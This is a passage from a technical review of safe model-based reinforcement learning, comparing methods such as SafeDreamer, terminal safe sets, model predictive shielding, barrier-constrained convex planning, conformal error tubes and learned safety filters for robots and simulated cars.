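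Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) report some evidence in *SafeDreamer* that the horizon matters even without model error. They ran the constrained cross-entropy method with the simulator as the model and a horizon of 15. The planner struggled to stay safe on a task with moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short horizon and the lack of a cost estimate beyond it. It also drew only 150 candidates per round, so a weak search may have contributed.

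### Estimating the cost after the last planned step

A cost critic is a network $V_c(s)$ that estimates the total discounted cost of following a given policy from state $s$ onwards. It learns from single transitions, by moving $V_c(s)$ towards $c+\gamma V_c(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. After a collision, the estimate rises first for the state just before it. Further updates carry the increase back to earlier states, until the critic also estimates a high cost for the state in which a car is 30 metres from the obstacle at full speed. If the planner adds $\gamma^H V_c(s_H)$ to the predicted cost of a plan, an 8-step plan that ends in that state no longer appears safe.

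SafeDreamer, the agent of Huang and colleagues, has a cost critic, a reward critic and a world model based on DreamerV3. The model's latent state combines a recurrent memory with 48 discrete variables, each with 48 possible values. From this state, it predicts the observation, the reward and the cost. The agent estimates the long-term cost of a predicted trajectory by working backwards from its last state:

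$$\hat C_H=V_c(s_H),\qquad \hat C_t=c(s_t)+\gamma\big[(1-\omega)\,V_c(s_{t+1})+\omega\,\hat C_{t+1}\big].$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model's step-by-step predictions. The critic would supply only the cost after the last step if $\omega=1$, and all the cost after the first step if $\omega=0$. Huang and colleagues use 0.95.

The simplest of SafeDreamer's three variants, OSRP, runs Wen and Topcu's constrained cross-entropy search before every action. The search has six rounds, each with 500 sequences of 15 actions. On tasks without images, OSRP adds 25 sequences per round from an actor, a policy network that Huang and colleagues trained only to maximize reward. A sequence is feasible if its predicted cost, scaled from 15 steps to the length of an episode, is below the cost limit. OSRP ranks the feasible sequences by a reward that includes the reward critic's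 estimate. After the last round, it draws one sequence from the final distribution and takes its first action.

For tasks with images, Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2. With an episode length of 1,000, the predicted cost of a plan must then stay below 0.03, so a single clear violation rules it out. They did not use a limit of 0, because the network predicts a small positive cost even in safe states, so that limit might rule out every plan.

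OSRP's feasibility test does not use the cost critic, so OSRP can make the same mistake as the planner in the braking example. Huang and colleagues left the critic out to avoid its errors, and they acknowledge that the test may fail if the agent has to detect a hazard earlier than the horizon allows.

Their second variant, OSRP-Lag, uses the critic to rank the feasible plans. It scores each plan by its predicted reward minus $\lambda\hat C$, and a PID controller adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ after each episode. This discourages plans that end in a dangerous state but doesn't exclude them. Huang and colleagues cap $\lambda$ at 0.1, so an expected later cost of 10 lowers a plan's score by at most 1.

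A critic's estimate also depends on the policy it assumes. SafeDreamer trains its critics on trajectories that the actor generates in the model. In the two planning variants, that actor ignores cost, so the cost critic probably overestimates the cost of a careful planner. This would fit Huang and colleagues' observation that OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP on the level 2 Goal task.

The third variant, BSRP-Lag, trains an actor on predicted trajectories of 15 steps instead of searching for actions, and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is $\lambda\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$ as long as $\lambda+\mu\Delta$ isn't negative, where $\Delta$ is $\hat C$ minus the limit. The squared term penalizes large excesses disproportionately, and its weight $\mu$ never falls during training. The critic's estimate directly shapes the policy, and choosing an action takes one evaluation of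 the network.

### SafeDreamer's results and limits

The main comparison covers five Safety-Gymnasium tasks that use camera input, with five runs each. After 2 million training steps, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a Bayesian world model, and its cost was 94.3% lower. LAMBDA normally uses a cost limit of 25, but Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 to match their own. The 94.3% figure compares the final policies over ten test episodes, so it doesn't show how many unsafe steps each agent took while learning.

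No variant was best on every task. On the Button task, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it predicts the obstacles' movement again before every action. On the Push task, the robot can push the box quickly by wedging its head into a gap in the box. BSRP-Lag learned this trick, but the two planning variants had difficulty finding it.

Huang and colleagues also compared BSRP-Lag with the original DreamerV3, which ignores cost, on two racing tasks. Both figures are totals per episode.

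| Task | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer cost | DreamerV3 return | DreamerV3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 763.1 | 0.04 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | 25.3 | 0.43 | 32.2 | 56.4 |

SafeDreamer gave up 2% of the return on the first task and 21% on the second. Its cost was close to zero after 200,000 steps on Car-Racing and 1.5 million on FormulaOne. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests after 4 million steps, with an average cost of 2.2 per episode. PPO with a penalty in its reward arrived 72% of the time with a cost of 14.1. Training and testing used the same road, so this result doesn't show how the agent would drive on a new one.

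The quality of the world model had a large effect. When Huang and colleagues removed the loss term that trains the model to reconstruct images, the cost did not fall during training. Giving unsafe examples more weight in the cost model's loss seemed to help, which they say is because such examples are rare.

*SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, criticizes earlier model-based methods, including SafeDreamer, for usually relying on costs defined in advance. SafeDreamer learns to predict cost from images, but the simulator has to label each training step as safe or unsafe. SafeDojo's method also needs such labels, so the two differ less than the criticism suggests.

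A more serious weakness is that SafeDreamer has no ensemble and no penalty for model uncertainty, so its planner and actor can exploit errors in the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* nevertheless lists it as a defence at the planning stage. A cost critic can also underestimate costs, and adding one doesn't show when its estimates are unreliable.

### How large a penalty must be

BSRP-Lag is one of the methods that train a policy inside the model instead of searching for a plan at every step. Thomas and colleagues worked out when a fixed penalty is enough to keep such a policy safe. They assume a deterministic environment and a designer who can list the unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the ground. The designer doesn't need to know which states are irrecoverable, but every irrecoverable state must lead to a violation within $H^*$ steps.

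In their modified problem, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-P$ at every step. Let the normal rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts, so its total discounted value is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-P\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The best safe action therefore beats every unsafe one if

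$$P>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty must exceed 0.11 if violations follow within 10 steps, 0.5 if within 40 and 151 if within 500. The required penalty grows with the delay because later penalties are discounted more.

This penalty can be calculated in advance from the range of rewards and $H^*$, unlike the fixed penalty for a self-driving car's collisions. This is possible because a violation ends all further reward and the aim is to have no violations, rather than a certain rate of them.

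The calculation also requires the true dynamics. To extend it to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues let the model predict a set of possible next states and assume that this set always contains the real one. They value each action by the worst state in the set, so the resulting value $\underline Q(s,a)$ is never above the true value. If some action has $\underline Q(s,a)\ge r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest $\underline Q$ must be safe, because no unsafe action can reach that value. Far from the data, the set has to be large, and often no action will pass the test, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's choice is safe.

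Their practical algorithm, SMBPO, departs from the theorem. An ensemble of networks predicts 10-step trajectories from states the agent has visited. SMBPO averages over the models instead of taking the worst case, which was too cautious and seemed to hamper exploration. It computes $P$ from the rewards observed so far. Its value function can account for a fall more than 10 steps ahead, as a cost critic does, but it no longer gives a guaranteed lower bound.

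Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, with five runs each. A violation meant the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, touched the ground with its head. Each violation ended the episode, so the violation count is the number of failed episodes. SMBPO earned about as much reward as several model-free safe methods and had far fewer violations.

### A cost limit for short trajectories

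When the designer allows some cost, a short horizon causes a different error. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, train PPO-Lagrangian on trajectories from an ensemble of networks. If the limit is 18 per episode but each predicted trajectory covers only a tenth of an episode, a policy with a cost of 10 per trajectory looks feasible, and the Lagrange multiplier would fall. It should rise, because the policy's cost over a full episode would be about 100.

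The obvious correction is to reduce the limit in the same proportion, to 1.8 per trajectory. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that this still led to violations, which they attribute to errors in the learned model. They therefore multiply the limit by a factor $\beta$ that they tune by hand. On the Goal task with Point, lowering $\beta$ reduced the cost, but a very small value also reduced the reward. (Their printed update for the multiplier has the wrong sign and would lower it when the cost is too high.)

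A single scaling factor can't replace a cost critic, because it assumes that cost accumulates at a steady rate. In the braking example, the first 8 steps cost nothing and the collision comes later, so the scaled cost is still zero, which is below any positive limit. Jayant and Bhatnagar use a cost critic to improve the policy, but they update the multiplier using only the cost of the truncated trajectory.

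They tested the method on the Goal task with Point and Car, using 15 hazards and eight seeds. It reached the reward of model-free PPO-Lagrangian after 450,000 steps instead of about 2 million, and they report about 60% fewer unsafe steps up to convergence. But at the same rate of violations, taking less than a quarter of the steps would have reduced unsafe steps by more than 75%. By these approximate figures, the agent was no safer per step, and the improvement came from converging in fewer steps. Fewer unsafe steps in total is still a benefit if the agent is trained on a physical robot.

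The comparison also included safe-LOOP, which plans online and adds a learned value estimate after the last planned step. The two methods had similar numbers of violations, but the policy trained in the model earned more reward and took much less computing time. When Huang and colleagues later tested this policy with a stricter limit of 2, its reward stopped rising once its cost was fairly low.

### Training robot policies in predicted video

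*SafeDojo* applies this approach to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A video model with 14 billion parameters predicts the camera images over the next 8 actions. It then continues from its own prediction, for up to 240 steps on most tasks and 512 on long ones. The trajectories can therefore cover a whole task, which reduces the need for a critic but allows prediction errors to build up.

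The training procedure works as follows:

1. The policy generates 16 trajectories from the same starting image and instruction.
2. One network scores the predicted images for success. A second network estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step.
3. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
4. The algorithm compares each trajectory's reward and cost with the group's averages, in units of the group's standard deviation. It subtracts the relative cost, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier, from the relative reward.
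5. It makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely, and raises the multiplier if the group's average cost exceeds 0.2.

This cost measure is looser than the evaluation, which counts any contact as a failure. A trajectory with certain contact at three steps and none at the others has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the limit.

The table shows the results on the benchmark's first level, where obstacles are close to the target object. Safe success means finishing the task without touching an obstacle. The last column averages the published results for 16 tasks. SafeVLA is a model-free method with a cost constraint, and AEGIS filters a policy's actions with a barrier condition.

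| Method | Task success | Safe success | Episodes without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |

SafeDojo and SafeVLA collided about equally often, and about 83% of each one's successful episodes were free of contact. SafeDojo's lead in safe success therefore comes from completing more tasks. On the second level, with obstacle positions not in the training data, the two were practically tied at 49.6% and 49.5%. On real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without contact, compared with 18 for SafeVLA.

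SafeDojo's clearer advantage is that it requires less unsafe experience. It used 750 recorded collision trajectories for each group of four tasks, all from simulation, and training the policy added none. Training one SafeVLA policy involved 4,282 unsafe trajectories.

The multiplier needed tuning because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. In one task, the safe success rate was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. According to the study, a predicted cost below the limit doesn't show that the deployed robot satisfies the original constraint.

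### Ending every plan in a safe region

Critics and trained policies estimate what will happen after the last planned step. A planner can avoid having to estimate this if it always has a way back to safety. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, require every plan to end in a terminal safe set, a region in which a known backup controller can keep the system forever. For a car, this could be the centre of the lane at low speed. At each step, the planner proceeds as follows:

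1. It searches for a plan whose predicted states all satisfy the constraints and whose last state lies in the terminal safe set.
2. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and stores the rest.
3. If it finds none, it carries out the next action of the stored plan. Once that plan has run out, the system is in the terminal safe set and the backup controller takes over.

The agent therefore never needs a new plan to stay safe. If the first plan is valid, its remaining actions are a valid way back at every later step.

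The predictions must hold despite model error, so Koller and colleagues predict regions instead of single states. They split the dynamics into a known prior model $h$ and an unknown error $g$, which a Gaussian process learns. In one dimension, a region that extends $l_t$ to either side of its centre grows to

$$l_{t+1}=|A|\,l_t+\beta_n\sigma_n+L_g\,l_t+\tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,l_t^2 .$$

Here $A$ is the slope of the prior model at the centre. The second term is the Gaussian process's error bound there, the third allows for changes in $g$ across the region, and the last covers the curvature of $h$. In several dimensions, the regions are ellipsoids, and the method encloses each sum of regions in a larger ellipsoid. With $A=1$, an error bound of 0.01, $L_g=0.1$ and no curvature, $l$ is 0.11 after 8 steps and 1.6 after 30, so a longer way back is harder to certify.

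The designer has to supply the following:

- A smooth prior model of the dynamics, for example from physics.
- A bound on the size and roughness of the model's error, measured with the kernel of the Gaussian process.
- The backup controller and its safe region. The controller must keep the system in this region despite model error.

In return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at every step. This is much stronger than a limit on expected cost. Koller and colleagues concede that a suitable controller and region are hard to find for general systems. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum. A follow-up paper, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), added a learning task with a pole on a cart.

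With a terminal safe set, a short horizon makes the agent slow instead of unsafe. Suppose the car counts as safe only when it stands still, and each braking step reduces its speed by 0.5 m/s. An 8-step plan can contain one step of driving and seven of braking, so the car can't sustain more than 3.5 m/s. Cruising at 20 m/s would require a horizon of 41 steps.

A larger safe region lets the car drive faster with the same planning horizon. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) enlarges the region by adding states from which the planner has already found a safe plan. Once the planner has found a way to stop from 3.5 m/s, a new plan only has to slow the car to that speed with enough room left to stop, so the car can cruise at 7 m/s. The method uses convex sets to keep the enlarged region simple.

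### Checking whether a backup policy can still recover

Koller and colleagues search at every step for a way to return the system to safety, whereas model predictive shielding only checks whether one known backup policy would do so. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) defines a state as recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system from that state into an invariant set within $N$ steps without a violation. An invariant set is a region where the backup policy is guaranteed to keep the system safe.

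Before the agent takes an action from the learned policy, the shield simulates that action followed by the backup policy. If the next state is recoverable, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an inductive argument for safety. Every recoverable state is safe, and the backup policy leads from one recoverable state to another, so an agent that starts in a recoverable state will always be in one.

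The learned policy can be any network, including one trained inside a world model, because the safety guarantee doesn't depend on its quality. But the designer must provide the backup policy and the invariant set, and the simulation must match reality. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the backup policy into two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot to an equilibrium, for example by braking to a stop, and a second policy keeps it there.

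*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the known dynamics with learned ones. The shield predicts a region for each future state under the backup policy, then checks that all the regions stay within the constraints and that the last one lies in the invariant set. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty. If each check has a 0.01% chance of failing, however, summing these chances over 1,000 steps only bounds the total risk at 10%.

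A shield with a single backup policy can be more cautious than necessary. If the backup only brakes, the shield keeps a car travelling at 20 m/s at least 40 metres from an obstacle, even if the car could easily steer around it. A planner that searches for its own way back to a safe state might find the steering manoeuvre.

The backup can also rely on a wrong definition of safety. Standing still protects a car from a fixed obstacle, but not from a truck approaching from behind. The designer would have to account for the truck's possible movements when defining the invariant set. This is harder with camera images, because the invariant set would have to be a region of the world model's latent space, where safe states are hard to specify.

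## Building the constraint into the optimizer: barrier conditions, convex programs and calibrated error bounds

A sampling planner applies a constraint only to plans it has already drawn, so it can fail to find a safe plan even when one exists. If a share $p$ of all action sequences is safe, $N$ independent draws all miss the safe ones with probability $(1-p)^N$. With $p=0.001$ and $N=500$, this probability is about 0.61.

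The share $p$ tends to shrink as plans get longer. Suppose half of the possible actions at every step keep the robot safe. Then about one in a thousand 10-step sequences is safe, but only about one in a million 20-step sequences is. Even 65,536 draws would include no safe 20-step plan 94% of the time.

CEM does better than this because its later rounds sample near the lowest-cost candidates. But a run that finds no safe plan doesn't show whether none exists or too few samples were drawn. After 500 unsafe draws from a fixed distribution, the probability $p$ of drawing a safe plan could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. The planner should search longer if safe plans are rare, but switch to a fallback if there are none.

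An optimizer that uses the constraint's gradient can move an unsafe plan towards safety instead of relying on random sampling to find a safe one. This requires a constraint that changes gradually with the state, unlike a yes-or-no safety label.

### A limit on how fast the agent may approach danger

Let $h(s)$ be a function that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the unsafe region. The discrete-time barrier condition is

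$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1 .$$

At each step, the agent may use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining distance from danger. Suppose $h$ is the distance to the nearest hazard minus a margin of 0.2 metres, and $\alpha=0.05$. A robot 1 metre from the hazard has $h=0.8$. The next value of $h$ must be at least 0.76, so the robot may move at most 4 centimetres closer. At 0.3 metres it may move only 5 millimetres closer. If it is already 10 centimetres inside the margin, $h$ is −0.1 and must rise to at least −0.095, so the robot must move at least 5 millimetres away from the hazard. With $\alpha=1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

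The condition can make a planner react to a danger beyond its planning horizon. The car in the earlier braking example drove at 20 m/s, could brake at 5 m/s² and planned 8 steps of 0.1 seconds. If $h$ is its distance to the obstacle and $\alpha=0.025$, the car may cover at most 2.5% of the remaining distance in each step. At 20 m/s it covers 2 metres per step, so it has to start slowing down about 80 metres away. The required braking is about 5 m/s², which the car can just manage. With $\alpha=0.05$, the condition would take effect only at 40 metres and require 10 m/s², so the car could not satisfy it.

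A function $h$ is therefore a valid barrier only if the agent can satisfy the condition from every state that $h$ counts as safe. Younger trains a network that uses the latent state to predict the distance to the nearest violation, then subtracts a margin $\epsilon$ from the prediction and sets $\alpha$ to 0.05. Training requires distance measurements, which the robot's sensors supply. The training doesn't check whether the robot can always slow down in time, so the learned function may not be a valid barrier everywhere.

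### Planning with a series of convex problems

Younger's agent learns only from recorded data, about 0.88 million transitions for level 1 of the Goal task and 1.15 million for level 2. Its world model encodes each observation as 32 numbers $z$. At every step, the planner looks for actions that solve

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r(z_k,a_k)+\gamma^H V(z_H)$$

subject to $z_{k+1}=f(z_k,a_k)$ and $h(z_{k+1})\ge(1-\alpha)h(z_k)$ at every step. Here $V$ estimates the reward after the last planned step. The full objective also has a very small penalty on large actions.

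The functions $f$, $r$, $V$ and $h$ are neural networks, so this problem can have many local optima. In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global one, and standard solvers find it reliably. Successive convex programming replaces the hard problem with a series of convex ones:

1. Start with a plan and predict its states with the model.
2. Linearize the problem by replacing each network with its tangent at those states.
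3. Solve the linearized problem, with a penalty for moving far from the old plan. The solver may break the barrier condition at a high price, so a solution always exists.
4. Test the step by running the new actions through the full networks. If the real improvement is at least a quarter of the predicted one, accept the new plan. Otherwise keep the old plan and double the penalty on moving. If the improvement is more than three quarters of the prediction, halve the penalty.
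5. Repeat from the second step until the plan hardly changes, or for at most 40 iterations.

The tangent is accurate only near the old plan. If $\beta$ limits how fast a network's slope can change, the tangent's error after a move of length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Younger keeps $\beta$ finite by using smooth activation functions and limiting the size of the weights. For one typical network, $\beta$ is at most 104. The worst-case error is then about 0.005 for a move of 0.01, but 0.52 for a move of 0.1, which is large for latent variables that the encoder keeps between −1 and 1. The planner tests every step because the error could be this large.

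Limiting the weights seemed to help. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the planner reached its 40-iteration cap less often than with unlimited weights. However, Younger trained only one model per setting, so differences between training runs could also explain the result.

When the search converges, its result provides information that a sampling planner can't. If the plan satisfies the barrier condition at every predicted step, Younger calls it certified, and to first order, no small change can improve it without breaking a constraint. If the plan still breaks the barrier condition, and the penalty for breaking it is high enough, no feasible plan exists nearby.

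The result applies only near the current plan. If hazards block every path on the left, there may still be a free path on the right that small changes to the plan won't reach, so the starting plan matters. Younger finds one with a small search, six rounds of 512 sequences, using model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a relative of CEM that gives better candidates exponentially more weight. The convex steps then refine either this plan or the remainder of the previous one, whichever scores better.

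### The comparison at equal planning time

Younger compared this combined planner with CEM and MPPI on both levels of the Goal task. All three used the same world model and barrier, and CEM and MPPI ranked feasible plans first. These two planners drew 65,536 sequences per round, which took about as long as the combined planner's whole computation.

In tests of 240 episodes per planner, 21% of the combined planner's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for both CEM and MPPI. Neither difference is statistically significant, because both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The convex planner failed in 58% of episodes when it didn't start from a sampled plan. Choosing a good starting plan therefore had a much larger effect than refining it.

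Even the combined planner's small lead over sampling depends on which models are included. The main comparison uses only the two models with a moderate limit on the weights. Across all six models Younger trained for this horizon, the combined planner's violation rate was 0.1 percentage points below MPPI's and 0.7 points above CEM's. So there is no good evidence that the convex steps made the agent safer than sampling did.

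Sampling more sequences didn't clearly help either. On level 1, CEM with 512 sequences per round had violations in 18% of episodes, against 26% with 65,536 sequences and 20% for the combined planner. The smaller search had a lower return than the combined planner (0.98 against 1.30), but it took 0.03 seconds per step instead of 0.4 to 0.7. A robot that has to choose ten actions per second could run the smaller search but not the combined planner.

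At longer horizons, violations were too few to compare safety, but the combined planner achieved significantly higher returns than the sampling planners given equal time. The table shows returns on level 1 over 30 episodes. The equal-time values follow from the differences Younger reports.

| Planner | Return, 20 steps | Return, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 2.34 | 2.26 |
| MPPI, equal time | 1.69 | 1.13 |
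| CEM, equal time | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| MPPI, 512 sequences | 2.07 | 1.59 |
| CEM, 512 sequences | 2.58 | 1.22 |

At 20 steps, the combined planner leads equal-time sampling largely because the large searches did badly. With 512 sequences per round, CEM earned more than it did with 95,040, and slightly more than the combined planner. Chance may explain part of this because there were so few episodes, but the equal-time comparison clearly overstates the combined planner's advantage. At 30 steps, the combined planner also earned more than both small searches, though only its lead over CEM can be distinguished from chance. It took 2.2 seconds per step at 20 steps and 3.6 at 30, and it converged on only 53% and 32% of steps, respectively.

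### A wider margin can make the robot less safe

The barrier condition applies to predicted states, so the margin $\epsilon$ is the planner's only allowance for model error. On level 1, widening the margin from 0 to 0.5 metres cut the share of episodes in which the combined planner violated the constraint from 57% to 7%. The return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres.

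On level 2, the share of episodes with violations fell from 37% without a margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres, where the average return was negative. The sampling planners showed the same pattern.

A wide margin leaves little free space. Level 1 has 8 hazards, each with a radius of 0.2 metres, in an area of 3 by 3 metres. Level 2 has 20 hazards and vases in an area of 4 by 4 metres, and the model counts any position within 0.3 metres of a vase's centre as a violation. By a rough calculation, a margin of 0.5 metres would leave about 25% of the floor free on level 1 and 11% on level 2 if the objects were placed at random.

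The planner's infeasibility signal fits this explanation. As the margin widened, the share of steps on which the planner converged without a feasible plan nearby rose from 0% to 26% on level 2, but only from 1% to 12% on level 1. The robot still has to act on these steps, and because Younger's system has no fallback, it carries out a plan that breaks the barrier condition even in the model.

With margins of at least 0.1 metres, a plan that broke the learned barrier condition was a useful warning of a violation. A violation followed within 10 steps for 3% of these plans, but for only 0.04% of the plans that satisfied the condition. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came after a warning. The warnings were equally good for CEM and MPPI, so a sampling planner with a learned barrier could also use them to trigger a backup policy. But 97% of warnings were not followed by a violation,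 so the backup would often take over unnecessarily.

### Turning measured errors into a margin

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the margin from the model's measured errors, whereas a fixed margin in metres stays the same however accurately the model predicts. Its planner, SLS², works from camera images. The latent state $s$ of the planner's world model also includes the change since the previous image, so that it describes motion.

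The errors become a bound through conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. For a plan of $T$ steps and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, it works as follows:

1. Take $n$ recorded transitions that were not used for training, and compute the error $e$ between the predicted and the real next state for each.
2. Convert each error into a score $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large the errors usually are in each direction.
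3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta/T)\rceil$ as the bound $q$.

With $\delta=0.1$, $T=10$ and $n=999$, the bound $q$ is the 990th smallest score. The score of a new transition then exceeds $q$ with probability at most 1%, and the chance of this at any of the 10 steps is at most 10%. With only 50 recorded transitions, the formula gives position 51, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite.

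This holds only if the new score is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means it is equally likely to have any rank among them. If the robot meets states where the model is less accurate than in the recordings, the new score is more likely to rank high and the probability no longer holds.

All errors with a score of at most $q$ form an ellipsoid around the predicted state. SLS² calculates how these errors spread along the plan to obtain a tube, which consists of a region for each step that should contain the real state. It optimizes the plan together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.01. Without feedback, the deviation can reach 0.10 after 10 steps. If feedback halves the existing deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 0.02. Feedback can therefore reduce the margin without a more accurate model.

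The planner then requires the whole tube to be safe. For a planned state $\zeta_k$, the constraint is

$$g(\zeta_k)+\eta+\tau_k\le0 .$$

The function $g$ comes from a classifier trained on images of safe and unsafe situations, and its value is higher for less safe states. The term $\tau_k$ is a linear estimate of the largest increase in $g$ within the tube. The threshold $\eta$ allows for classifier errors. Nath and colleagues calculate it by applying conformal prediction to unsafe images only, so it limits the share of unsafe states that the planner accepts as safe. Another constraint keeps the tube inside a region that contains about 90% of the recorded states.

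### What the probability covers

The theorem states that the real latent states and the actions stay inside their tubes for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes exchangeability, that the planner's ellipsoids are large enough at the states the robot actually reaches, and that the feedback keeps the linearized system inside the tube. The proof has no term for the error caused by curvature in the learned dynamics, which Younger's smoothness conditions are designed to limit.

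The theorem also doesn't account for classifier errors, so a robot can stay inside its tube and still break the constraint if the classifier labels an unsafe part of the tube as safe. The probability applies to a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, not to a whole episode in which the robot replans at every step.

In their experiments, Nath and colleagues set the calibration failure probability $\alpha$ to 0.1 on two tasks and 0.4 on the third. If $\alpha$ applies to a whole plan, the tubes hold with a probability of at least 90% on the first two tasks and at least 60% on the third. If it applies to each step, the guaranteed probability falls to 50% for the task with 5-step plans and to zero for the two with 10-step plans.

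The source of the calibration data is another weakness. Nath and colleagues describe the data as held out in the main text, but say in the appendix that it comes from the same expert recordings as the training data. They argue that the recorded transitions resemble those the planner encounters. But if the model was trained on the same transitions, its errors on them are probably smaller than on new ones, which would make the bound too low.

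### Results with error tubes

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in simulation on three tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to reach a target pose without folding into a forbidden range of angles. In Cube, a gripper has to move a cube while staying below 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms carry a rope over an obstacle. For each task, the table shows the share of about 35 runs that had no violation and, after the slash, the share that also reached the goal.

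| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Learned recovery filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| No constraints | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The second row isolates the effect of the tubes because its planner uses the same model, classifier and restriction to familiar states. On Cube, adding tubes tripled the share of safe runs. The tubes added almost no time on Reacher and Cube, where each step took about 0.36 seconds, and 9% on Rope. This comparison is stronger evidence for allowing for model error than many earlier ones, which changed several parts of the planner at once.

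It is weaker evidence for the stated probabilities. Even 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 8%. On Rope, all the runs were safe although the guarantee for the tubes was at most 60%, so the guarantee alone can't explain the result.

Like Younger's planner, SLS² starts from a plan that MPPI finds by sampling. In a test on Reacher without constraints, a gradient-based planner reached the goal in 84% of episodes, and CEM with the same world model did so in 57%. CEM had much less computing time, however, at 0.07 seconds per step compared with 0.43 for the gradient-based planner.

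### A filter trained inside the model

Solving an optimization problem over many future steps before every action is slow. A safety filter can avoid this by correcting the action that a separate policy proposes. The shields described earlier correct it with a backup policy supplied by the designer. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which instead trains the filter by reinforcement learning inside the learned model, where its failures do no harm.

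In each state $s$, the filter outputs a vector $w$ and a number $b$ that divide the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. If the policy proposes $\pi(s)$, the agent carries out

$$\arg\min_a\lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top a\ge b ,$$

the closest allowed action. Suppose a robot has two motors, the policy proposes $(0.8,\,0.2)$, and the filter outputs $w=(-1,0)$ and $b=-0.5$. The first motor may then run at 0.5 at most, so the robot carries out $(0.5,\,0.2)$.

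The filter earns a reward of 1 for every predicted step on which the state is safe and the model is sufficiently certain. Eisele and colleagues consider the model certain enough when the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble's prediction is below a threshold. If either condition fails, the episode ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for their discount factor of 0.99. The filter therefore has to avoid unfamiliar situations as strictly as dangerous ones. A further term penalizes it for forbidding more actions than necessary.

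With this reward, the filter's value $Q$ also gives a lower limit on the expected number of steps before the agent leaves the region:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_F]\ge\log_{\gamma}\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}.$$

A value of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps, and a value of 90 to at least 298. The limit applies to the exact value in the model, so it holds in practice only if the network's estimate of $Q$ and the model are both accurate.

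Training follows the usual model-based loop, with an extra step for the filter. In each round, Eisele and colleagues refit the ensemble and train a new filter entirely in the ensemble's simulations. They then train a new control policy, with the filter restricting its actions, using the ensemble and 40,000 steps in the real environment. As data accumulates, the region where the ensemble has low uncertainty grows, and the filter allows more actions.

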